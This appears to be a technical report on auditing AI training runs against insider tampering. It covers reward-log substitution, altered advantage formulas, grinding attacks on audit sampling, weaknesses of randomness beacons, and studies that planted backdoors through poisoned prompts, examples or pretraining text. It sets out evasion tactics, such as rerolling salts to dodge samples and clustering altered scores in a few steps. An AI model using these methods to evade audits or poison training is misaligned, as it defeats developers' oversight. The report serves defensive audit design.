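An insider could write a transcript by hand, or take one from another model, and add it to the batch as an attempt by the model being trained. If the text deserves a high score, the declared grader will give it one, and the replay will match the logged score.

To detect this, the auditor can use the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote the episode. Training software often saves these because it needs them for the weight update. The auditor loads the policy checkpoint named in the record, runs it once over the transcript and compares the resulting probabilities with the saved ones. Text from elsewhere will tend to contain tokens that this model would rarely have chosen. Verma notes that this pass takes much less compute than generating the text.

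Even honestly reported probabilities won't always match exactly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the software that generates episodes and the software that trains on them can compute quite different probabilities for the same text, partly because they divide the arithmetic among processors differently. The paper provides replacement routines that make the two agree bit for bit.

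Regenerating the episode from its random seed would be a stronger test, but it won't work for every task. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether agents have completed tasks on a computer, notes that rerunning an agent might not leave the machine in the same state as the original run.

An insider can also select among genuine attempts, for example by having the model answer a question 1,000 times and logging the 16 answers that best serve their purpose. Each of the 16 would pass the probability check, but the generation servers' count would reveal the other 984. The developer can prevent this selection by deriving generation seeds from a committed master seed, as it does for grading seeds.

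### From committed scores to advantages

Even if the log is complete and its scores are genuine, the insider can change how the software clips, weights or normalizes them. Suppose a developer declares that it will clip each score to between 0 and 1, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation. The insider has secretly raised the upper limit from 1 to 2, and the log contains the following raw scores for a group of eight attempts.

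| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed raw score | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Score after the declared limits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recomputed advantage | +1.15 | +1.15 | +1.15 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Advantage used in training | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.95 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.11 |

The auditor starts from the raw scores and applies the declared limits, which gives the second row. The eight numbers sum to 4, so the mean is 0.5. Six of them differ from the mean by 0.5 and two equal it, so the variance is 6 × 0.25 ÷ 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Attempt 1 should have an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.433 = +1.15. Training used +1.57, which pushes the model toward that attempt 36% harder than the declared limits would. Replaying the grader would not reveal this discrepancy,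 because all eight raw scores are genuine.

The declaration has to specify the whole advantage formula. Some software divides by one less than the number of attempts when it computes the variance, which would make the honest advantage +1.08. VeriCUA adds a small constant for numerical stability and normalizes over the whole batch instead of a group, so recomputing one advantage requires every score in the batch.

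Switching algorithms can have a much larger effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) compare how several training algorithms weight a question the model answers correctly with probability q. RLOO leaves the advantage unscaled, GRPO (the method DeepSeek used) divides it by the square root of q(1 − q), and MaxRL divides it by q. At q = 0.25, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 under RLOO, 1.73 under GRPO and 3 under MaxRL. An insider who switched selected tasks from RLOO to MaxRL could quadruple the effect of those successes without changing a score.

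The auditor can open every score here instead of sampling. With a separate salt for each field, opening one score takes about 170 bytes, so all 5 million would take less than a gigabyte. An ordinary computer can then recompute every advantage in the run and compare it with the logged one. The developer should commit to the logged advantages before each weight update. But an insider who keeps a second ledger can still log the correct advantages and train on different ones.

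### Linking each log to the next checkpoint

The developer can link the log to the model by writing each step's Merkle root into the next checkpoint before hashing that checkpoint. The next step's episodes then include the hash to identify their policy checkpoint, so each root depends on the previous one. To replace the log for step 2,000, an insider would have to recompute every later hash, including those the auditor already holds.

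The chain also makes it harder to pass off the log of a clean decoy run as the history of a tampered model. The auditor checks that the last checkpoint in the chain contains the weights the developer releases.

The software can write the root of an accurate log next to weights trained on false scores. To test whether the weights came from the logged scores, the auditor loads the checkpoint from before a training step, runs the declared optimizer on the logged episodes and recomputed advantages, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If training used a different score, an unlogged episode or an altered advantage, the two sets of weights should differ.

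The developer has to keep the checkpoints until the auditor has chosen which steps to repeat. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a checkpoint might hold each parameter and the optimizer's two running averages for it. At 4 bytes per number, one checkpoint would take 84 gigabytes, and 9,766 of them would take about 820 terabytes. Saving every fifth checkpoint cuts this to about 164 terabytes, but the auditor must then repeat up to five steps to check one. The auditor could also draw steps at intervals during the run, so the developer can delete the unselected checkpoints sooner.

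### Experiments on repeating training steps

The ReplayAudit system by Xia and colleagues repeats steps in this way for fine-tuning jobs. Besides committing to its records, the company being audited saves a checkpoint every few steps. Each checkpoint contains the trainable weights, the optimizer's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset, since a change in any of these can change the next update. After the company seals its records and a step is drawn, the auditor restores the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results with the records.

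In the largest complete audit, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. They planted three faults:

| Step | Planted fault | Recorded value | Recomputed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | False report of the loss (the model's training error) | 1.567 | 1.317 |
| 35 | False report of the size of the weight update | 0 | 0.085 |
| 51 | Skipped weight update | 0 | 0.062 |

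The system drew ten target steps at random, giving extra weight to steps with unusual readings. The auditor's program accepted the first seven targets, rejected step 35 and stopped before reaching step 51, which was also in the sample. The researchers then directed the program to steps 19 and 51, and it rejected both. It did accept an honest step.

This is good evidence that the procedure works, but it comes from only one random draw. The fault caught at step 35 was a false report about a correct update. The skipped update at step 51 is closer to a second ledger, because the weights themselves were not what the agreed training procedure would have produced. The program rejected that update only in the separate test.

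The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. It repeated 34 steps to examine eight targets, because it had to start from earlier checkpoints and sometimes verify the preceding step as well. Xia and colleagues require results to match to the last bit, because an attacker could hide a series of small changes within any tolerance. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly on the same type of hardware and software. The settings that made this possible and the record-keeping slowed the training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text. This slowdown affects every step, including those the auditor doesn't check.

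*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs less computation, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The auditor starts from the previous checkpoint, retrains only the last layers of the network, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the developer's. Honest repeat runs show how much distance to expect from ordinary variation, and the auditor rejects a step if its distance is above a threshold. Because fewer layers were retrained, checking a step took as little as a third of the time needed to train it.

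The tests used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and poisoned examples that taught a model to refuse harmless requests or answer dangerous ones when a trigger appeared. With 10% of a batch poisoned, the last layer's weights shifted noticeably in most of the models. In Llama-3.2-1B the shift appeared only at 50%, although including a few more layers improved detection. The method also caught developers who secretly trained for up to three extra steps. It became less reliable when the auditor checked several steps at once, because the frozen early layers grew more out of date.

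Seddik and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where the change could be much smaller. One altered score in a batch of 512 affects 0.2% of the episodes directly, far below the 10% in their experiments. Requiring an exact match would expose even that change, but a threshold might miss it.

### Earlier work

These systems build on several years of research into verifying training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that developers hand over their data, code and checkpoints to an auditor. They found that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, so the auditor can test whether each checkpoint was trained on the data claimed for it. They also fixed the order of the data with a seed derived from the dataset, to stop developers from inventing a false training history that leads to the same weights.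 Their checks added as little as 1.3% to the original computation, but they acknowledged that the checks would almost certainly miss a change to a few data points.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, addressed differences between processors that can prevent an auditor from reproducing a training run exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 gives 0.200000018, while 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.200000003. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the tiny differences grow over a long run. The researchers had the developer compute at higher precision, round regularly and log the direction of the rounding, which let an auditor reproduce training exactly on three types of graphics processor. They tested the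 method on an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

The auditor repeats the entire training run and keeps a Merkle tree of the checkpoints. If the tree's root differs from the developer's, a binary search finds the first step at which the two runs disagree. For 9,766 steps, the search would take about 14 comparisons, but the auditor would first have to complete a second training run.

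### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

Ordinary fine-tuning uses data that exist before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own data as it changes, often on separate machines that don't wait for each other. *DORA* (2026) describes such an asynchronous system, in which one batch can contain episodes from several versions of the model, up to a declared limit on how many versions old they may be. The weight update corrects for each episode's age using the probabilities assigned to its text by the version that wrote it. The auditor therefore needs the version and token probabilities for every episode in the batch. An insider who altered those probabilities could change an episode's influence without changing its score or advantage.

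Sometimes a single episode spans two versions of the model's weights. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a setup in which the generation server pauses to receive new weights but keeps its stored intermediate results. An episode in progress can then continue under the new weights using calculations from the old ones. The model also sends each token through only some of its parts, and that routing can differ between generation and training. The developers record the routing during generation and reuse it in training, and an auditor would need the same record.

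The auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by taking the logged episodes as given and repeating only the weight update. But the log must then record exactly which episodes entered each batch, in what order and on which processors. A log sorted by episode number would lose this information, because asynchronous episodes finish out of order.

Small errors also grow quickly. Sheng and colleagues saved the episodes and scores from a reinforcement learning run and applied the same updates to a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy's accuracy on a set of math problems rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With a standard correction for outdated episodes, the copy's accuracy followed the original's until about step 600, then dropped sharply. They explain that once the copy differs slightly from the model that wrote the episodes, part of the update pushes the two further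 apart. Perfectly deterministic updates would avoid this. Without them, an auditor should rerun short stretches from saved checkpoints instead of the whole run.

Checking that a model retrained from the log performs as well as the original can't replace exact comparison, because similar performance is very weak evidence of which scores the developer used. In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues trained copies to imitate all the saved answers, right and wrong, without using the scores. When a copy was trained on the batches in their original order, its performance stayed within about one percentage point of the original's on average across four benchmarks. When a copy was trained on the batches in reverse order, its accuracy on one math benchmark rose from 57% to 70% and then fell back to 57%.

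### Altered steps outside the sample

An auditor who repeats only some steps can miss the altered ones. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random checks in a 200-step run have a 5% chance of including a bad step if there is only one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. Starting from an earlier checkpoint helps because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the selected step. In one of their examples with a checkpoint every five steps, ten randomly selected steps would give the auditor a 55% chance of repeating at least one of five skipped updates.

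In the 5-million-episode run, suppose the insider keeps a clean log but trains on 500 altered scores, and the auditor repeats 100 of the 9,766 steps exactly. If the insider puts each altered score in a different step, the auditor has a better than 99% chance of selecting at least one of those steps. If the insider puts 100 altered scores in each of five steps, the chance falls to about 5%. Repeating 1,000 steps would raise it to about 42%, but would mean redoing about a tenth of the run's weight updates.

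## Drawing a sample that nobody can predict or steer

An audit may need two random samples, one of episodes to grade again and one of training steps to repeat. The insider must not know either sample before the seal, and nobody should be able to influence either one afterwards. An insider could pick a sample that still looks random.

### Grinding

In the simplest method, the auditor treats the log's Merkle root as a random number and computes the sample from it, with no outside source of randomness. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, and changing any record changes the sample.

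However, the insider sees the root before anyone else. They can compute the sample and check whether it includes an altered record. If it does, they can change something harmless, such as one random salt, to get a new root and an unrelated sample without editing any record's contents. They repeat this until the sample contains no altered records, then submit that root. This attack is called grinding. *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (Gaži, Quader and Russell, 2025) describes it as resampling a random value several times and picking the most desirable outcome.

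Suppose the substitution rate *p* is 1% and the audit draws 299 episodes. One draw misses every altered episode with probability 0.99^299, or about 5%, so the audit has about a 95% chance of catching an insider who gets only one draw. An insider who can redraw needs about 20 tries on average to get a sample with no altered episodes. Each try involves rehashing one record, recomputing the hashes above it, drawing the sample and comparing it with a list of the altered episodes. If that takes 10 microseconds, 20 tries take a fifth of a millisecond.

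Sending a root to the auditor after every training step doesn't prevent this. By the last step, the insider can no longer change the earlier records, but they can still vary the salts in that step's 512 records and produce as many final roots as they like.

The auditor could instead draw so many episodes that grinding becomes impractical. Suppose the insider can afford 2^40 tries, about 1.1 trillion. At 10 microseconds each, a thousand processor cores would finish in about three hours. To keep the insider's overall chance of escape at 5%, a single draw may miss with a probability of at most 0.05 ÷ 2^40. The sample size *n* then has to satisfy:

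0.99^n ≤ 0.05 ÷ 2^40

n ≥ (ln 20 + 40 × ln 2) ÷ (−ln 0.99) = (3.00 + 27.73) ÷ 0.01005 ≈ 3,060

The auditor would have to replay about ten times as many episodes to get the protection that 299 seemed to offer, and 69 more each time the insider's number of tries doubles again. Using a random value that the insider can't see until after the seal takes much less work.

### A grinding experiment

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measures how easily an attacker can grind a similar audit, which checks whether a company ran the language model it advertised. The system divides the model's computation into chunks, commits to the values passed between them, and then proves that a random sample of chunks was computed according to the model's rules. It also checks the two chunks that handle the prompt and the answer every time.

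The experiment used the small language model GPT-2, and the system sampled from the other 25 chunks. The researchers forged one value between two chunks, which made both chunks invalid. The attacker then kept replacing the commitment to the forged value until the sample avoided both. Each try took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker didn't have to run the model again. The researchers repeated the attack 200 times for each sample size. For comparison, they also fixed the commitment and drew samples using 2,000 different challenge values.

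| Chunks sampled | Predicted chance of escaping one draw | Measured escape rate with a fixed commitment | Expected tries when grinding | Average tries measured | Most tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 77.0% | 75.5% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 63.3% | 61.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 35.0% | 33.9% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 |

A single draw of ten chunks should expose the forgery about two times in three. The grinding attacker escaped after three tries on average, and the longest attempt took 16 tries, or about 0.2 seconds. Once the commitment was fixed, the escape rate fell to 33.9%, close to the predicted 35%.

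The comparison used made-up text strings as challenge values, so it tested the sampling method but not a real source of randomness. Lim and Yong's software can accept an outside random value, but whoever deploys it must supply the service that registers commitments and enforces the order of events. Grinding a reward log would probably be faster than in their experiment, because hashing takes much less computation than their type of commitment.

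### From the seal to a list of episodes

The following procedure prevents the insider from testing samples in advance:

1. Before training, the developer and auditor publish the sampling rule. It specifies the number of episodes to draw, which records are eligible, the source of randomness, and the program that will choose the episodes.
2. At the end of the run, the auditor accepts exactly one root, along with the number of records it covers, and signs both.
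3. An independent party, such as the witnesses who sign the log's roots, records the time of the seal.
4. The auditor takes the first value that a randomness beacon issues after that time. A beacon is a public service that issues unpredictable values on a schedule.
5. The auditor hashes the beacon value together with the root. The result is called the seed.
6. The program expands the seed into a list of episode numbers without repeats.

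Before training, Xia and colleagues likewise register the sample size, the beacon and the rule for choosing its value, so nobody can adjust these after seeing the log.

A spot check needs separate evidence of when the developer's commitment became binding because, as Lim and Yong point out, a timestamp on the beacon value doesn't establish this. An insider who could backdate the commitment could read the beacon value first, then try different commitments until one produced a favorable sample.

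The beacon value makes the seed unpredictable. The root ties the seed to one log, so two runs sealed at the same moment will get unrelated samples. If the auditor also needs to choose training steps to repeat, the program can draw both lists from the same seed by using a different label for each, such as "episodes" and "steps".

For a log of N records, the program could work like this:

```
seed  = hash(run name, beacon value, root)
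limit = largest multiple of N that is no greater than 2^64
count = 0

until the list has n episodes:
    x = first 64 bits of hash(seed, "episodes", count)
    count = count + 1
    if x >= limit: ignore x and continue
    episode = (x mod N) + 1
    if episode is not on the list: add it
```

Here "x mod N" means the remainder after dividing x by N. The limit is there because remainders can favor some episodes over others. Suppose a run of 5 million episodes were sampled using 24-bit numbers, which have 16,777,216 possible values. Each of the first 1,777,216 episodes would correspond to four values, and each later episode to only three. The early episodes would be a third more likely to appear in the sample, and an insider who knew this would alter the later ones.

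*A guide on how to use drand properly* (McClurg, 2023) recommends discarding the numbers that cause the imbalance and drawing again, as the limit does here. With 64-bit numbers the bias would be negligible even without this step, but the correction takes almost no extra work. In a draw of 299 episodes from 5 million, the chance that any number comes up twice is less than 1%.

The developer and auditor should each run their own copy of the program and compare the lists. They need to agree beforehand on details such as how to write the record count and the root as bytes, or they will get different samples from the same seed.

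### How drand produces its values

One suitable beacon is drand, run by a coalition called the League of Entropy. Its quicknet network issues a value every three seconds (Romailler, 2023, *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*).

The servers first create a signing key together, with each server holding only a share of it. Every three seconds, each server uses its share to sign the number of the current round, and enough of these partial signatures can be combined into one complete signature. The random value is the hash of that signature, as drand's documentation explains. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the servers can't produce several values and pick one.

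Anyone with the network's public key can check the signature. An auditor who already has the right key could even get the beacon value from the developer. An insider who replaced the key in the auditor's software could supply their own values, so the sampling rule published before training should include the key. The auditor should also save the 48-byte signature so that others can check the draw years later.

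At quicknet's launch in 2023, a complete signature required 12 of the network's 22 servers. In 2026, drand's website described the League as a coalition of 15 independent organizations. But the threshold is a number of servers, and League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* page lists several of them under the name of one company, Protocol Labs. An attacker might therefore be able to control enough servers by compromising a smaller number of organizations.

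The key and the round number already determine every future quicknet value, so the values are unpredictable only as long as nobody has enough shares to compute them. drand's *Security Model* says that an attacker who controls a threshold of servers can predict every value but can't change any of them. Prediction is enough to defeat a reward audit, because the insider could compute the value for the round they expect the auditor to use, then try different salts until the resulting sample missed every altered episode. At a *p* of 1% and 299 samples, they would again need about 20 tries.

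The operators can make it harder for an attacker to collect enough shares gradually by replacing all the shares from time to time, which makes old ones useless for signing. This doesn't help if the attacker has already held a full threshold of shares, because they could have reconstructed the key, and replacing the shares leaves the key unchanged.

Someone without a threshold of shares can still interfere in smaller ways. An attacker who listens to the traffic between servers might assemble a value a fraction of a second early. One who takes about half the servers offline and controls another might see a value first and delay its release. Neither attack helps the insider if an independent party recorded the seal before the round was due, because the honest servers don't sign a round in advance.

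Clocks can disagree slightly, so a margin between the seal and the round is sensible. Algorand's *Usage and Best Practices for Randomness Beacon* tells users of that blockchain's own beacon to commit publicly several rounds ahead. An auditor could use the first quicknet round due at least a minute after the seal. For a seal at noon UTC on December 1, 2026, that would be round 34,441,032, due at 12:01. Anyone can calculate the round from quicknet's published start time and three-second interval, so nobody has to choose it.

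If an attack or outage halts the network, the auditor should wait for the chosen round, because its value will be the same however late it arrives. A rule that skips to the next available round would let an attacker who saw an unfavorable value early suppress it and get another draw. The published rule should also name a fallback in case the network shuts down permanently.

Drand has been reliable. Its status page showed 100% uptime over a 90-day period in mid-2026. The data storage network Filecoin uses drand to decide who adds each block to its blockchain, according to League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, so an outage would be noticed quickly. But the software has had at least one serious flaw. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) reports that a vulnerability with a potentially very high impact entered the code in June 2024 and that a League member found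 it only in February 2025. The developers released a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the vulnerability on any major installation, because an attack would have been immediately obvious.

Other public sources of randomness may be easier to manipulate. Gaži and colleagues note that many blockchains use beacons whose participants can bias the result by trying many inputs. Some programmers have used the hash of a future block as a random number. The blockchain code library *future-drand* describes this practice as flawed and insecure, and has programs commit to a future drand value instead.

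### Using the auditor's own random number

An auditor could avoid depending on a beacon by generating a random number privately after the seal. This is simple and works well if everyone trusts the auditor. But outsiders could not tell if a dishonest auditor had agreed on a number with the insider before the seal, drawn repeatedly until the sample looked clean, or steered the sample toward episodes it wanted to read, such as those containing a competitor's most valuable tasks.

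McClurg describes the same problem in public lotteries. A government that distributes welfare payments at random might ask a charity to draw the numbers, but someone could pressure the charity.

The audit rules can prevent the auditor from choosing the number later by requiring the auditor to generate it before training and publish its hash. After the seal, the auditor reveals the number and anyone can check it against the hash. But the number has to stay secret for the whole run, which may last months. If it leaks, the insider can combine it with one root after another until the sample misses every altered episode.

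A verifiable random function has similar strengths and weaknesses. It uses a secret key to compute exactly one output for each input, along with a proof that the output is correct. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose which computers will check a language model's work. The central scheduler holds the key, and the function's input includes a hash of the user's request. In a reward audit, the auditor could hold the key and use the sealed root as the input. The auditor couldn't choose the output for a given root, but could secretly test many candidate roots for an insider before one is sealed.

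Some partial audits depend on keeping the selection rule secret. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proposes checking the layers of a model that score highest on a measure of sensitivity, and assumes that the company doesn't know how the auditor selects them. Anyone who learns a fixed ranking rule like this knows which layers the auditor will skip. The rule for a random draw can be completely public, because only the seed has to stay unknown until the seal.

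The safest arrangement combines both sources. The auditor publishes the hash of a secret number before training, waits for the beacon value after the seal, and then reveals the number. The seed is:

seed = hash(run name, beacon value, auditor's number, root)

| Source of the seed, besides the root | Who could know the sample before the seal | Who could steer the sample | Can outsiders check the draw? |
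|---|---|---|---|
| Public beacon | Someone with a threshold of the beacon's key shares | The same attacker, by grinding the root | Yes |
| Auditor's number, chosen after the seal | Anyone with whom the auditor agreed on it in advance | The auditor | No |
| Auditor's number, fixed before training | The auditor and anyone who obtains the number | Anyone who has the number and can change the log | Yes, after the auditor reveals it |
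| Beacon and auditor's fixed number | Someone who has both secrets | The same attacker, or an auditor who refuses to reveal the number | Yes, after the auditor reveals it |

Combining the auditor's number with the beacon's output means an attacker must both obtain the number and break the beacon to learn the sample. This matters most if the suspected insider works for a government, which might have the means to attack drand's servers.

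The auditor gains one new opportunity to cheat, because once the beacon value is public, the auditor can compute the sample before anyone else. A corrupt auditor who sees an altered episode in the sample could claim to have lost the secret number and ask for a new draw. To prevent this, the auditor could leave a sealed copy of the number with a second organization.

Another option is timelock encryption, which quicknet supports. The auditor encrypts the number so that anyone can decrypt it once the chosen beacon round is public, and nobody can withhold it. But an attacker with a threshold of drand's key shares could decrypt the number early, and combining it with the beacon would then be no safer than using the beacon alone. The sealed copy keeps the two secrets separate, so it is the better choice if the beacon's security is in doubt.

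### Several roots, several rounds and retries

A good source of randomness doesn't help if the insider gets more than one draw. If a single draw misses with a probability of 5%, the probability that at least one of *k* draws misses is 1 − 0.95^k. The insider's probability of escaping therefore rises to nearly 10% with two draws, 64% with 20, and about 95% with 60.

If the registration service accepts any number of roots, the insider can register 20 versions of the log that differ only in one salt, wait for the beacon value, and present whichever version has a clean sample. The timestamps would look correct because every root was registered before the beacon value appeared. Lim and Yong therefore require the service to accept exactly one commitment for each session before any random value is available. In a reward audit, the auditor should sign one root for the run and reject all others.

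The same thing happens if the developer can choose the beacon round. Quicknet issues 20 values a minute, so an insider who may use any value from the first three minutes after the seal has 60 chances. Choosing among old values is worse, because the insider can look them up before finishing the log.

Software can easily overlook the date of a beacon value, as a test by Xia and colleagues shows. In a run of 20 training steps, they used a genuine quicknet value to select three steps, one of which contained a planted forgery, and the software caught it. But the value came from round 2,398,884, which by quicknet's published schedule was due in November 2023, about three years before the paper. The test is evidence that the software can use a real beacon value, but in a live audit an insider could have known that value from the start. The auditor's software should calculate the required round from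 the time of the seal and reject every other round. In one test, Lim and Yong's verifier rejected a proof because the random value it was given selected different chunks.

Retries are harder to rule out because some have innocent explanations. A file in the log might really be corrupted, but if the auditor simply accepts a corrected version and draws again, the insider gets a second chance. The auditor should keep the original root and sample, examine every record that differs between the two versions, and add any new draw to the first rather than replace it.

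An insider could also disguise a retry as a new audit. After an unfavorable draw, the developer might declare the run abandoned, rename it and submit the same model with a new log. Lim and Yong warn that new session identifiers must not give anyone another chance to pass the same check. The auditor can guard against this by listing the final checkpoint hash from every audit, including abandoned ones. If the same weights appear under another name, the original draw still applies. An insider could change a few weights slightly to get a different hash, so the auditor should also compare the step-by-step roots, which would match up to the point where the two histories diverged.

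## How small a substitution rate can matter

A sample that is too small will miss tampering even if it is unpredictable, and the right size depends on the lowest substitution rate worth catching. The studies below don't measure how few deliberate substitutions would change a model in a large run, so the auditor has to estimate that number from experiments on random scoring errors and other kinds of tampering.

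### One altered score in a group of eight

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice. DeepSeek's formula gives the following advantages, first with the original scores and then with one score changed.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest advantage | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
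| Advantage if attempt 8 changes to 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Advantage if attempt 2 changes to 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

When attempt 8 becomes a false success, the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.484. The advantage of attempt 8 rises by 1.87. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the other seven lose 1.87 between them, and nearly half of that loss falls on the two correct attempts.

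Only attempt 8 would fail a replay, because the other seven scores are genuine. The substitution rate *p* therefore understates how much of the run the insider has affected. If 500 altered scores are in 500 different groups of eight, they change the advantages of 4,000 episodes.

If the training software discards groups with uniform scores, scoring one of eight failed attempts as a success would also add all eight episodes to training.

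### Random errors and targeted substitutions

Models can tolerate a surprising number of random scoring errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this with a single number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. If both are 10%, right answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap between these averages, called J, shrinks from 1 to 0.8. As long as J is above zero, the model mostly learns the right thing more slowly. At zero the scores no longer favor right answers, and below zero training favors wrong ones. Experiments on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted scores found the boundary at zero, as predicted.

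By this formula, flipping 1% of scores at random would reduce J only to 0.98. In practice, some models have still trained well at much higher rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors, including several in which researchers deliberately altered scores. In one, flipping the scores for 40% of questions left Qwen2.5-7B with 72.0% accuracy on a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% after clean training, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%. In another study, flipping 10% of individual scores lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third study, which used a fixed training length and omitted the usual limit on the size of each update, random flips lowered performance by up to 30.7 points.

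Benchmark accuracy may understate how much wrong rewards harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that many of the test questions were already in the model's training data. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

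Random errors do limited damage partly because they cancel out, with some pushing the model toward a given habit and others pushing it away. If 500 pushes of equal size each went one way or the other at random, the net effect would typically be about the square root of 500, or 22 pushes. An insider who rewards the same habit 500 times pushes the model in the same direction each time, so the net effect is 500 pushes.

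Gupta and Joshi report similar tests on arithmetic tasks, again with altered scores. When the grader wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct scoring. When it rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that earned the false reward only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start of training and how much extra reward the trigger earned.

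This limits what an insider can do with scores alone, because training can only reward behavior that the model already produces. If a behavior initially appears in one of every 100,000 episodes, a run of 5 million episodes gives the insider about 50 chances to reward it at that rate. If the rewards work, the behavior becomes more common, and code that rewards every instance will alter more and more scores. *p* therefore rises during the run unless the insider caps it.

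### Experiments with planted behavior

Researchers have planted hidden behavior by altering a much smaller share of the data than the random-noise experiments did. Most of them changed something other than reward scores:

- Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, changed prompts in reinforcement learning and left the grader alone. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger.
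- Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, changed written training examples and the labels that say which of two answers is better.
- Lamerton and Roger used written example conversations to train their secretly loyal models.
- Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied training shared among many computers, where untrusted participants submitted doctored answers that the grader scored honestly.
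- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in the text that a model learns from before any of these later stages.

| Study | Model | Share altered | Result when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 200 prompts, about 2% | Harmful answers rose from 9% to 76% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.5% of the examples of refusals and 1% of preference labels | Harmful answers in 100% of tests |
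| Lamerton and Roger | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 3.1% to 12.5% of examples | Loyal behavior in 56% to 65% of tests |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 25% of answers | Planted phrase in almost 100% of honest participants' answers, without needing a trigger |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.1% of the text | Attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries for 93% of prompts |

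The experiment by Guo and colleagues is the closest to the case of an insider altering scores. They used reinforcement learning with a rule-based grader and groups of eight attempts per prompt. Five passes through 200 poisoned prompts produced about 8,000 episodes. The prompts were designed so that harmful answers tended to earn the reward and refusals did not. A replay would have matched every score, but the effect on the model should resemble that of an insider giving harmful answers undeserved high scores.

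Guo and colleagues also found that about 50 written examples could plant a backdoor as effectively as 200 prompts in reinforcement learning. Experiments with written examples may therefore underestimate how much score tampering is needed to plant one. However, the backdoor planted through reinforcement learning succeeded in 82% of tests on unfamiliar kinds of harmful tasks, compared with 39% for the one planted with written examples.

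In the experiment by Blagoev and colleagues, the grader rewarded doctored answers because their final results were correct. A single advantage applies to every word of an answer, so training also reinforced the irrelevant phrase the attackers had inserted. Each update used 384 answers, and the phrase had spread to nearly all honest participants' answers after about 3,800 doctored ones. The attack failed when the attackers doctored a much smaller share of answers and spread them over many groups. A similar attack lost little of its effect when they controlled every answer in a group. An insider might likewise manage with a lower *p* by concentrating altered scores in a few groups.

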